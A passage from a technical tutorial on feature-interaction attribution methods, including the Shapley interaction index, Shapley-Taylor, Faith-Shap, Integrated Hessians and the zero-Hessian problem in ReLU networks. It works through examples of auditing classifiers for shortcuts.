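Guillermo Owen introduced the pairwise version in 1972. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups, and in 1999 he and Marc Roubens derived it from axioms. Their distinctive axiom is recursion. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains that, under this axiom, the interaction in a group equals the interaction among the remaining members when one member is present, minus the same quantity when that member is absent. With the tag always on, the hurdle and the outline share a payoff of 1, so the outline's Shapley value is 1/2. It falls to 0 with the tag always off, so the difference is again 1/2.

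Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index as an alternative. Its user first chooses the largest group size to report, $k$. A group smaller than $k$ gets only its own dividend. The dividend of a set larger than $k$ goes in equal shares to the groups of size $k$ inside it:

$$I_{\mathrm{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} a(S) & \text{if } |S| < k, \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} a(T)\Big/\binom{|T|}{k} & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

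The binomial coefficient is the number of groups of size $k$ in $T$. With $k = 2$, each of the triple's three pairs gets 1/3 and each single feature gets 0. The index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point. The scores of the smaller groups are the series' lower terms, and those of the largest groups are its remainder.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They look for scores $E$ that reproduce the set function as well as possible when one adds them up, by minimising

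$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E(T)\Big)^2 .$$

The weights $\mu$ force an exact match when all features are off and when all are on. In between, they favour very small and very large subsets. With $k = 2$, their general solution simplifies to

$$E(\{i,j\}) = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{6\,a(T)}{|T|(|T|+1)}, \qquad E(\{i\}) = a(\{i\}) - \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \ge 3} \frac{2(|T|-2)\,a(T)}{|T|(|T|+1)} .$$

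We can solve the three-feature case by hand. By symmetry, all single features get the same score $e$ and all pairs get the same score $p$. The scores must match the output exactly when all three features are on, so $3e + 3p = 1$. With one or two features on, the true output is 0, while the scores sum to $e$ and $2e + p$ respectively. Subsets of one and two features have equal weight here, so we minimise $e^2 + (2e + p)^2$. The solution is $e = -1/6$ and $p = 1/2$.

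### What an auditor would conclude

The table compares these results with those for a second invented classifier, which outputs 1 if at least two of the three features are present. Each pair of features has a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of −2.

| | All three needed | Any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one, two or three features on | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shapley interaction index: each pair, each single | 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 |
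| Shapley-Taylor: each pair, each single | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| Faith-Shap: each pair, each single | 1/2, −1/6 | 0, 1/3 |

An auditor who sees only the Shapley interaction index of the first classifier, and reads the single-feature scores as main effects, would conclude that a tag by itself adds 1/3 to the horse score, when it adds nothing. The six scores also sum to 2.5, although the output rises by only 1, because the single-feature scores already add up to the whole joint effect and the pair scores count it again. The surplus grows with the number of features in the joint effect. If ten features raise the output by 1 only when all are present, the pair scores alone sum to 5.

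Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a correction that subtracts half the sum of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value. The scores then add up to the correct total, but the single-feature scores in this example become −1/6, the same as in Faith-Shap.

The auditor would correctly conclude from the Shapley-Taylor scores that no feature has an effect on its own. They might also conclude, wrongly for both classifiers, that a tag and a hurdle together add 1/3. That combination has no effect on the first classifier, but it makes the second label a car as a horse. The two classifiers have identical Shapley-Taylor scores, so the auditor could not detect the second one's error from them.

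Faith-Shap's scores make sense only as a sum. The tag's score of −1/6 keeps the pair scores from overshooting, so an auditor who reads it alone would wrongly conclude that the tag counts slightly against "horse". The sum predicts −1/6 with one feature on, 1/6 with two and 1 with three. The first two predictions are each off by 1/6, and no other pairwise scores do better under these weights.

Supporters of each index have a counterexample to the other. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index using the classifier where any two features suffice, which they call the majority function. They find it odd that the index gives every pair a score of zero when the function is all about interaction. The score for the tag and the outline is zero because it averages their interaction of +1 when the hurdle is off and −1 when it is on. Faith-Shap also gives every pair a score of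 zero here.

Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley-Taylor with an example of a task for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per member, minus 0.2 for each pair in it, because some pairs do not get along. The full group of 11 therefore produces 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, although every group of two to ten people has positive output. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.191 per pair, close to the 1 per member and −0.2 per pair used to define the task.

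All three indices give the same pair scores if no set larger than a pair has a nonzero dividend. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier with no interactions above pairs for a rare immune disorder and applies it to records of 222 patients. Its coefficients are Shapley interaction indices for symptoms and pairs of symptoms. The single-symptom coefficients are Shapley values, so each includes half of the symptom's pair interactions, although the paper describes them as independent contributions. When a patient fully has both symptoms in a pair, the model multiplies the pair coefficient by zero, because the single coefficients already contain the joint effect.

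### The axioms

The indices come with axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable score should meet. "Efficiency" is the game-theory name for completeness.

| Axiom | Requirement | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The scores of a weighted sum of two set functions are the weighted sums of their scores | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy | A feature that adds the same amount in every context gets that amount and has no interactions | yes | yes | yes |
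| Symmetry | Relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | All scores add up to the output with everything on minus the output with everything off | no | yes | yes |
| Interaction distribution | If a function pays only when all of a set $T$ is on, smaller groups inside $T$ get zero, unless they have the largest size reported | no | yes | no |

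The three-feature example illustrates each "no" in the table. The Shapley interaction index violates efficiency because its scores sum to 2.5. It also violates interaction distribution because it gives single features a score of 1/3, even though the function is nonzero only when all three features are present. Faith-Shap violates interaction distribution for the same reason, since it gives single features a score of −1/6.

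The Shapley value is the only single-feature score that satisfies the first four axioms, which is a large part of its appeal. Many interaction indices satisfy all four, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which give different scores.

Dhamdhere and colleagues show that Shapley-Taylor is the only index that satisfies all five axioms, including the fifth, interaction distribution. Any set function is a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 when every feature in a particular set is present and 0 otherwise. By linearity, the scores for these simple functions determine the scores for any set function. In the three-feature example, interaction distribution sets the single-feature scores to 0. Symmetry makes the three pair scores equal, and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each pair gets 1/3. If there were a fourth feature that had no effect, the dummy axiom would give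 it and every pair containing it a score of 0.

Tsai and colleagues object that interaction distribution and recursion are less natural than the original axioms and seem chosen to force a unique answer. They obtain uniqueness by requiring the scores to be the best fit to the set function for some choice of weights. This is also a choice, because it assumes that squared error and a sum of pairwise terms are the right standard. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that their scores for the largest groups considered mix those groups' own interactions with those of bigger sets.

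The axioms also apply to the set function, not directly to the classifier. The tag-only classifier ignores the outline, but with conditional draws the outline still changes $v$ because it changes how likely a tag is. The outline is therefore not a dummy feature of $v$, so the dummy axiom does not rule out an interaction between the outline and the tag. All three indices give the pair −0.4 without breaking any axiom.

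### Distributing joint effects

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) puts these methods into one framework. It extends dividends to continuous inputs and calls the result synergy functions. The synergy of a set of features is the part of the model's output that varies with all of them and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. With a baseline of zero, the function $3 + x_1^2 + x_1x_2^2$ has synergies of 3 for the empty set, $x_1^2$ for feature 1 and $x_1x_2^2$ for the pair. The paper proves that every function has exactly one decomposition into synergies for a given baseline.

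A method is then a rule for distributing synergies among groups of features, and each axiom restricts that rule. Completeness requires the method to distribute each synergy in full. The dummy axiom requires each synergy to go only to groups within the feature set that produced it. For binary features, symmetry requires groups of the same size within that set to receive equal shares. Shapley-Taylor assigns the synergies of large feature sets only to the largest groups it reports, whereas other rules spread them over groups of several sizes.

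Equal shares are questionable when the features play unequal roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features going from 0 to 2. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, because the output is zero unless both are on. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output and $x_2$ 1/101, in proportion to their exponents. A set function contains only the outputs with each feature "on" or "off", so an index built on it cannot distinguish the two features.

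When a synergy involves more features than the largest groups being scored, the Sum of Powers method divides it among those groups, as Shapley-Taylor does, but takes the exponents into account. For $x_1^4x_2x_3$ with scores up to pairs, each pair that includes $x_1$ gets 5/12 and the other pair gets 2/12, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The paper that proposes Sum of Powers also criticises Integrated Hessians for assigning part of a pure pairwise product to single features.

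Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because different sets of axioms lead to different unique methods. They suggest choosing a method to fit the purpose. One that passes synergies only to the largest groups suits a search for strong interactions of a given size, while one that spreads them more widely suits a study of interactions of every size up to a limit. They also warn that these methods may all be a poor fit for models with no baseline that represents absence.

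An auditor searching for unknown shortcuts has reason to use Shapley-Taylor, because it scores what each feature does alone and assigns joint effects to pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies film reviews. In a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" equaled 0.48 of the total change in the score, while "A" had a main effect of almost zero. They attribute the interaction to "crisp" counting for more at the start of a review. That is a plausible shortcut, since "A" expresses no opinion, and main effects alone would not have revealed it. To save time, they computed interactions only among words with high Integrated Gradients scores, so the search could miss a word whose main effect and interactions cancel out.

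Faith-Shap suits an auditor who wants to predict how the output will change after several edits, because its scores approximate the output for every subset of features. In a 2022 test on BERT, Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of 0.818 between "never" and "forgot" in a positive review, although each word alone had a negative score. The Shapley interaction index is useful for questions about two particular features, such as how much a tag changes the average contribution of the outline.

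If the auditor already suspects the tag, they can avoid much of this choice by treating the picture as two features, the tag and everything else. No set is then larger than a pair, so all three indices give that pair the same four-term difference. The auditor still has to decide what to put in the tag's place.

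## Integrated Hessians, second derivatives summed along a path

The indices in the previous section use only the outputs with each feature fully on or fully off. Integrated Hessians also uses the classifier's behaviour in between by adding up second derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) proposed it in *Explaining Explanations* as a general method for neural networks. The journal version (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) compares it with more alternatives.

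### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$. With the baseline held fixed, this score depends only on the input, so it is itself a function that Integrated Gradients can explain. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply the method a second time:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x)).$$

$\Gamma_{ij}$ is the part of feature $i$'s score that comes from feature $j$. If $i$ is the photographer's tag and $j$ is the outline of a horse, $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the part of the tag's score that comes from the outline.

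The derivation takes two steps. The first is to find how $\phi_i$ changes with another feature, $x_j$. Increasing $x_j$ by a small amount moves a point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the integration path by only $\alpha$ times that amount, so the chain rule adds a factor of $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

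The second step averages this slope over the points $x' + \beta(x - x')$, with $\beta$ going from 0 to 1, and multiplies by $x_j - x'_j$. At each of those points, feature $i$ has moved only a fraction $\beta$ of the way from its baseline, so the factor in front becomes $\beta(x_i - x'_i)$. The result for two different features is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

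For a feature with itself, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ also changes with $x_i$, so the product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

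With $n$ features, the scores form an $n \times n$ table with the entries $\Gamma_{ii}$ on its diagonal. Each pair of features has two off-diagonal entries, $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$.

Although there are two integrals, all the derivatives come from the same straight line, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the position only through their product. Writing $t = \alpha\beta$ turns the double integral into a single one:

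$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 (-t\ln t)\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,dt .$$

The weight $-t\ln t$ is zero at both ends of the line and largest about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input. The second derivative at the input therefore does not affect the score.

The method needs useful second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus before computing the scores.

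### Computing the scores

In practice, software replaces the integrals with a sum over $k \times m$ points:

$$\hat\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \frac{\ell}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{m}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \tfrac{\ell p}{km}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\cdot\frac{1}{km}.$$

Janizek and colleagues report that fewer than 300 points were enough for every problem they tried, and about 50 for most. They considered the number sufficient when the scores added up to approximately the change in output from the baseline to the input. Larger models and inputs with more features generally need more points.

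The product $x_1x_2$ shows how large the error can be. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact value of $\Gamma_{12}$ is 0.25. The sum above gives 0.327 with 49 points and 0.280 with 289, because it evaluates each step at its far end. Evaluating each step at its midpoint gives exactly 0.25. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking whether all the entries in the table add up to the change in output. With 49 far-end points, the four entries total 1.31, but the output rises by only 1.

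Some data have no natural baseline. For these, Janizek and colleagues propose Expected Hessians, which draws many baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$, usually the training data. It extends Expected Gradients, a 2019 method for single features. For two different features, the score is

$$\Gamma^{\mathrm{EH}}_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha,\beta \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\,\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right],$$

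where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws and $U(0,1)$ means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The diagonal has the same extra first-derivative term as before. Each score is the average of the Integrated Hessians scores for the individual baselines. The whole table adds up to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines.

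In one test on simulated data with products of feature pairs, Janizek and colleagues compared two single baselines with two distributions of baselines. Both distributions did better than either single baseline, and drawing baselines from the training data did best. But if a shortcut is common in the training data, many of the baselines contain it. In the earlier example, 45% of pictures have both the tag and the outline, 45% have neither, and 10% have only one. For a classifier that computes tag times outline, only the baselines with neither feature contribute to $\Gamma_{12}$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

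### The axioms

At the baseline, every Integrated Gradients score is zero. By completeness, the entries in row $i$ therefore add up to feature $i$'s Integrated Gradients score, and the whole table adds up to the change in output:

$$\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_i(x), \qquad \sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Rearranging the first equation gives $\Gamma_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Gamma_{ij}$. Janizek and colleagues call this diagonal entry the main effect of feature $i$, because it is what remains of the feature's score after subtracting its entries with other features. If those entries are all zero, the main effect equals the Integrated Gradients score.

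This makes Integrated Hessians a convenient second step after a heatmap. If a tag has a high Integrated Gradients score, its row shows how much of that score comes from each of the other features. The Shapley-Taylor index, when computed up to pairs, also relates interaction scores to Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its single-feature score plus half the sum of its pair scores. In the earlier example where all three features are needed, each feature has a single-feature score of 0 and two pair scores of 1/3, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Janizek and colleagues say the index has no such relation, and they count this as an advantage of Integrated Hessians.

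Integrated Hessians also satisfies several other axioms:

- Interaction symmetry: $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$, as long as the second derivatives are continuous.
- Linearity, as for the Shapley-style indices.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Methods that read interactions from the weights of the first layer do not have this property.
- Interaction sensitivity: if only two features differ from the baseline, their entries account for the whole change in output, and all other entries are zero.
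- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and both have the same input and baseline values, they have equal interactions with any third feature.

Janizek and colleagues state the last axiom for every feature, including the two being swapped, but that version is false. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), $\Gamma_{11}$ is 1 and $\Gamma_{12}$ is 0, although the two features are interchangeable.

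The Integrated Hessians paper shows that the method satisfies its axioms, but it does not prove that no other method does. Sarpong and Commey nonetheless credit the paper with a theorem that Integrated Hessians is the only method consistent with the axioms of Integrated Gradients. One of the paper's two theorems bounds the number of sample points for a one-layer SoftPlus network, and the other is about a competing method.

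In principle, one can apply Integrated Gradients a third time to score triples of features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) develops this idea for attribution methods in general, applying the method once for each feature in the group. If the method is Integrated Gradients, the scores for pairs match those of Integrated Hessians.

### A product of two features

The clearest objection to Integrated Hessians comes from the function $f = x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$. Applying it again splits each of these scores equally between the two features, so all four entries are the same:

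$$\Gamma_{11} = \Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = \Gamma_{22} = \frac{x_1x_2}{4}.$$

Half of the output ends up on the diagonal, where Janizek and colleagues read it as main effects. But neither feature has any effect when the other is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore criticise the method, arguing that the product is a pure interaction and all of it should go to the pair.

The problem can be much worse when the features have unequal exponents. For $x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}$, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the diagonal entry of feature $i$ gets $m_i^2/(m_1+m_2)^2$ of the output, and the two off-diagonal entries together get $2m_1m_2/(m_1+m_2)^2$. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, about 98% of the output therefore appears as a main effect of $x_1$ and only 2% as interaction, although the output is zero whenever $x_2$ is zero.

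The table shows the consequences for the four horse classifiers, where $s$ is the tag and $c$ is the outline. The formula for "either one suffices" is now $s + c - sc$, which gives the same four outputs as the earlier $\min(1, s + c)$ but has no sharp bend.

| | Tag only | Weighted sum | Either one suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $s$ | $0.5s + 0.5c$ | $s + c - sc$ | $sc$ |
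| Effect of the tag alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal entry of the tag | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal entry of the outline | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four-term difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Each off-diagonal entry | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The scores still distinguish the four classifiers, and the interactions have the correct signs. But an auditor who reads the diagonal as a main effect would wrongly conclude that the tag alone adds 0.25 to the last classifier's horse logit, and would expect the tag to raise that logit for a car.

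For these four formulas, the auditor can correct the scores by multiplying an off-diagonal entry by 4 to get the four-term difference, and subtracting the original off-diagonal entry from a diagonal entry to get that feature's effect alone. The correction does not work for every function. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (1, 1), multiplying by 4 gives 0.04 instead of 1. It also fails for $\min(1, s + c)$, which bends sharply. If the bend is smoothed only slightly, the off-diagonal entries are about −0.17, while those of $s + c - sc$ are −0.25, even though both functions have the same on/off outputs.

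One defence of the method is that its entries divide each feature's Integrated Gradients score among the features, rather than isolating what each feature does by itself. The score of $x_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$, which depends equally on both features, so it is reasonable to attribute half of it to $x_1$ itself. Janizek and colleagues describe $\Gamma_{ij}$ as an explanation of feature $i$'s importance in terms of feature $j$'s value. On this reading, the entries are correct, but "main effect" is the wrong name for those on the diagonal. An auditor should not use them to measure what a tag does by itself.

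The axioms do not determine a unique table for this product. A table with zeros on the diagonal and $x_1x_2/2$ in each off-diagonal entry is also symmetric, and its rows also add up to the Integrated Gradients scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that computes the effects of single features and pairs directly from on/off outputs, and uses Integrated Hessians only for effects that involve three or more features. This version assigns the whole product to the pair. The direct computation needs an output for the baseline, each single feature and each pair, which is 125,251 outputs for 500 features.

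### Is Shapley-Taylor an approximation of it?

The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs and Integrated Hessians give different scores for the product at (1, 1). Shapley-Taylor gives the pair a score of 1 and each single feature 0. The two off-diagonal entries of Integrated Hessians add up to 0.5, and its diagonal entries are 0.25 each. Sarpong and Commey describe Shapley-Taylor as an approximation of the Integrated Hessians integral that samples subsets of features, but more sampling would not bring the two methods closer here, because Shapley-Taylor needs only the four on/off outputs and its score is already exact.

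The closer discrete counterpart of Integrated Hessians is the Shapley value applied to itself. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through this for a function with a main effect and an interaction $I$ between two features, where each of the four entries gets $I/4$, as in the product. But the two methods can disagree. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (1, 1), the repeated Shapley value still gives each entry 0.25, because it uses only the function's outputs with each feature on or off.

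### The XOR network

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the value of interactions with a network that computes XOR, so its output is high only when exactly one of two features is on. The output at (1, 1) is therefore the same as at the baseline, (0, 0).

Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 at (1, 1), the same as at the baseline. Along the line between the two points, the output rises and then falls, so the positive and negative slopes cancel out. At (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives 5.48 for each diagonal entry and −5.48 for each off-diagonal entry, while at (0, 0) all four entries are zero. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it therefore shows that each feature raises the output and that their interaction lowers it again.

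The sizes need careful interpretation for the same reason as in the product. In the simplest formula for XOR, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, switching on one feature alone raises the output by 1, but at (1, 1) Integrated Hessians gives 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. Likewise, the value of 5.48 does not directly measure how much one feature alone raises the network's output.

Janizek and colleagues also use this network to argue against taking the Hessian only at the input. The network's output is flat at all four on/off inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero and don't reveal the interaction. Integrated Hessians detects it by using second derivatives at points along the line.

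In the earlier XOR task with a shortcut, a classifier that relied on the shortcut would have off-diagonal entries near zero for the two XOR features. Janizek and colleagues did not test this case, since their network had only the two XOR features.

### The simulated tests of 2020 and 2021

Remove and Retrain is a benchmark for single-feature scores. Testers remove the features a method ranks highest, retrain the network and measure how much its performance drops. A larger drop means the method is better at finding important features.

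Removing an interaction is harder. In $x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_3x_4$, the only interaction is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes the output more because their main effects are larger. Janizek and colleagues therefore simulated data with known interactions and changed the labels instead of the inputs. They drew ten independent features from a normal distribution and chose 20 of the 45 possible pairs. Each label was a weighted sum of one term per chosen pair. To remove an interaction, they multiplied its term by random noise.

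They ran the test with five kinds of term: the product, maximum and minimum of the two features, and the cosine and hyperbolic tangent of their sum. The network had three layers of 64 ReLU units and explained over 99% of the variance in the original labels. After each removal, they retrained the network five times and measured its error on new data.

For all five kinds of term, the error rose faster with the rankings from Integrated Hessians than with those from the non-Shapley methods, including the Hessian at the input. The sampled Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index did about as well as Integrated Hessians but took much longer to compute.

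The benchmark tests whether a method ranks the interactions correctly. It can't detect the problem with the product, because reducing every interaction to a quarter of its size leaves the ranking unchanged. It also has no shortcuts, since the features were independent and every interaction was part of the rule that generated the labels.

The researchers also checked that the scores depend on what the network has learned. They trained a network on labels made from all ten pairwise products of five features, then compared its scores with those of a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases. This basic check is useful because a method that gave similar scores for trained and untrained networks would be little help in finding learned shortcuts.

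For the timing test, Janizek and colleagues used a five-layer network with 128 units per layer and computed all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs with 5, 50 or 500 features. The Shapley interaction index, estimated from 200 samples, did not finish with 500 features and would have taken about 1,000 hours. In their 2020 preprint, they report that Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features but became more practical as the number grew. Several competing methods need fewer calculations in theory, but Integrated Hessians gains its advantage from graphics processors, which can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

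A typical image has far more than five hundred features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, which form about 11 billion pairs. The timings therefore don't show that an auditor could search every pair for a shortcut.

### "This movie was not bad"

In the best-known example, Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers of film reviews. One was DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from reviews. The other was a small convolutional network trained only on the reviews. On held-out reviews, DistilBERT was 91% accurate and the convolutional network was 82% accurate.

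For the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%. To compare the two models, the researchers computed scores for the numbers that represent each word, then summed these scores for each word and pair of words. They used a padding token's representation as the baseline and took 256 sample points.

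In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" is a negative word. The smaller convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". This fits the explanation that DistilBERT had learned how negation works and the convolutional network had not.

The scores also differ greatly in size, with the figure's colour scale going up to 0.4 for DistilBERT but only to 0.0015 for the convolutional network. The smaller network may have classified the sentence mainly by adding up evidence from single words, in which case its negative interactions would explain little of the error. Readers can't check this from the figure, because the researchers left out the diagonal entries to make the interactions easier to see.

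The comparison also uses only one sentence. Measuring the small network's output on many sentences with and without "not" could test whether it ignores negation. Treating "bad" as negative regardless of context would be a shortcut in a broad sense, since it works on most reviews and fails on negated ones, but the researchers did not test this.

Another of their examples shows why an auditor needs to know the direction of the features' separate effects to interpret the sign of an interaction. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives had positive interactions with each other. DistilBERT was already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, so the extra adjectives could hardly lower the score further. Suppose "bad" or "terrible" alone lowers a score from 0 to $-1$, and both together also lower it to $-1$. The four-term difference is then $-1 + 1 + 1 + 0 =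 +1$. Two redundant features therefore have a positive interaction if each lowers the score, and a negative one if each raises it.

### Interactions that could be shortcuts

Some of the other examples are closer to an audit. In a negative review that mentions "this english trifle", DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "this" and "english". Janizek and colleagues wonder whether the dataset favours English films, but a general preference for them would appear mostly as a main effect of "english" rather than an interaction. An auditor could test for this preference by replacing "english" with other nationalities in many reviews and checking whether the output changes.

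A model of heart disease shows that an interaction can be hard to judge even after an auditor has found it. Janizek and colleagues trained a small network on records of 298 patients, 60 of whom they held out for testing, and explained it with Expected Hessians. The network predicted a higher risk for patients with calcium in more of their major blood vessels, but this effect was weaker for women. The researchers connect the result to the under-recognition of heart disease in women, and also note that women with the same risk factors are less likely to have visible disease. The interaction score would be the same whether the network was copying doctors' failure to diagnose women or using a real difference in risk, which would be legitimate.

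In a third example, the researchers could check an interaction directly against independent data, which few audits for shortcuts can do. They trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs. Using Integrated Hessians, they found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. They then used data on each drug alone, which had not been used to train the network, to identify the samples in which the two drugs actually strengthened each other. The interaction scores were higher in those samples than in the others ($p = 2.31 \times 10^{-4}$). For this pair, at least, the network had learned something about the drugs that held outside its training data.

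Janizek's later work on shortcuts used different tools. His *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models* (2022) includes both Integrated Hessians and a study of shortcuts in systems that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. For the X-rays, he and his colleagues used saliency maps (heatmaps of single-pixel scores) and generative models, which produce altered images that show how the classes differ. He explains that image models may rely on complex patterns that are hard to describe pixel by pixel. *H-Sets* (2026) returns to second derivatives for image classifiers, but starts from interacting pairs of pixels to find larger groups.

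## Flat ReLU regions and how they are smoothed

Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives, but in a ReLU network these are zero at almost every input. ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$, is the only activation function in common image networks such as ResNet and VGG. If an auditor applied Integrated Hessians to one of these networks without changes, it would give the tag and the outline an interaction of zero even if the classifier needed both. On a task that requires combining features, the auditor might then mistake the zero for evidence of a shortcut.

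### Why the Hessian is zero

For any given input, each ReLU unit either passes on its value or outputs zero. The points where units switch between the two divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, the network's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its slopes are constant and its second derivatives are zero. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) calls this the "zero-Hessian" problem.

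All the curvature lies on the boundaries between regions, where the slopes jump. The boundaries are so thin that a sample point almost never falls on one. Even when a point does, standard software returns zero, because it treats ReLU's second derivative as zero everywhere.

Features can still interact, because one feature can determine which region an input is in, and therefore the slope of another feature. A single unit is enough to show this:

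$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Let $x_1$ be the tag and $x_2$ the outline. The output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so the four-term difference is 1.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal $t$ and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2t - 1)$. It stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1. Integrated Gradients correctly gives each feature 0.5. In an unsmoothed Integrated Hessians sum, however, every second derivative is zero, so the off-diagonal entries are zero. Each diagonal entry keeps only its first-derivative term, which is

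$$\int_{1/2}^{1} (-\ln t)\,dt = \frac{1 - \ln 2}{2} \approx 0.153.$$

With enough sample points, the whole table therefore adds up to about 0.307, although the output rises by 1.

To find the correct scores, replace the sharp bend with a smooth one and make it steadily sharper. The curvature then gathers into a narrow spike at $t = 1/2$, and the off-diagonal entries approach

$$\Gamma_{12} = \tfrac12\left(-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12\right) = \frac{\ln 2}{4} \approx 0.173.$$

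The factor of 1/2 in front appears because $x_1 + x_2$ grows twice as fast as $t$. Each diagonal entry gains the same 0.173 and becomes about 0.327. The four entries now add up to 1.

An auditor can detect the failure from the completeness gap, which is 0.693 here. But a gap shows only that the path crossed a boundary. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)$ leaves the same gap, although it depends on one feature and has no interactions. Gaps can also cancel. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4 - 1)$ with all four features on, the output change and the unsmoothed total are both zero, even though two interactions are missing from the total. Comparing each row's sum with that feature's Integrated Gradients score is safer. In this example, the first row sums to 0.153 instead of 0.5.

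Explaining the probability instead of the logit does not solve the problem. Converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so the second derivatives are no longer zero. But in a two-class model, the mixed derivative inside a region is the product of the logit's slopes with respect to the two features and a factor that depends on the logit, so it doesn't show whether the network combines the features.

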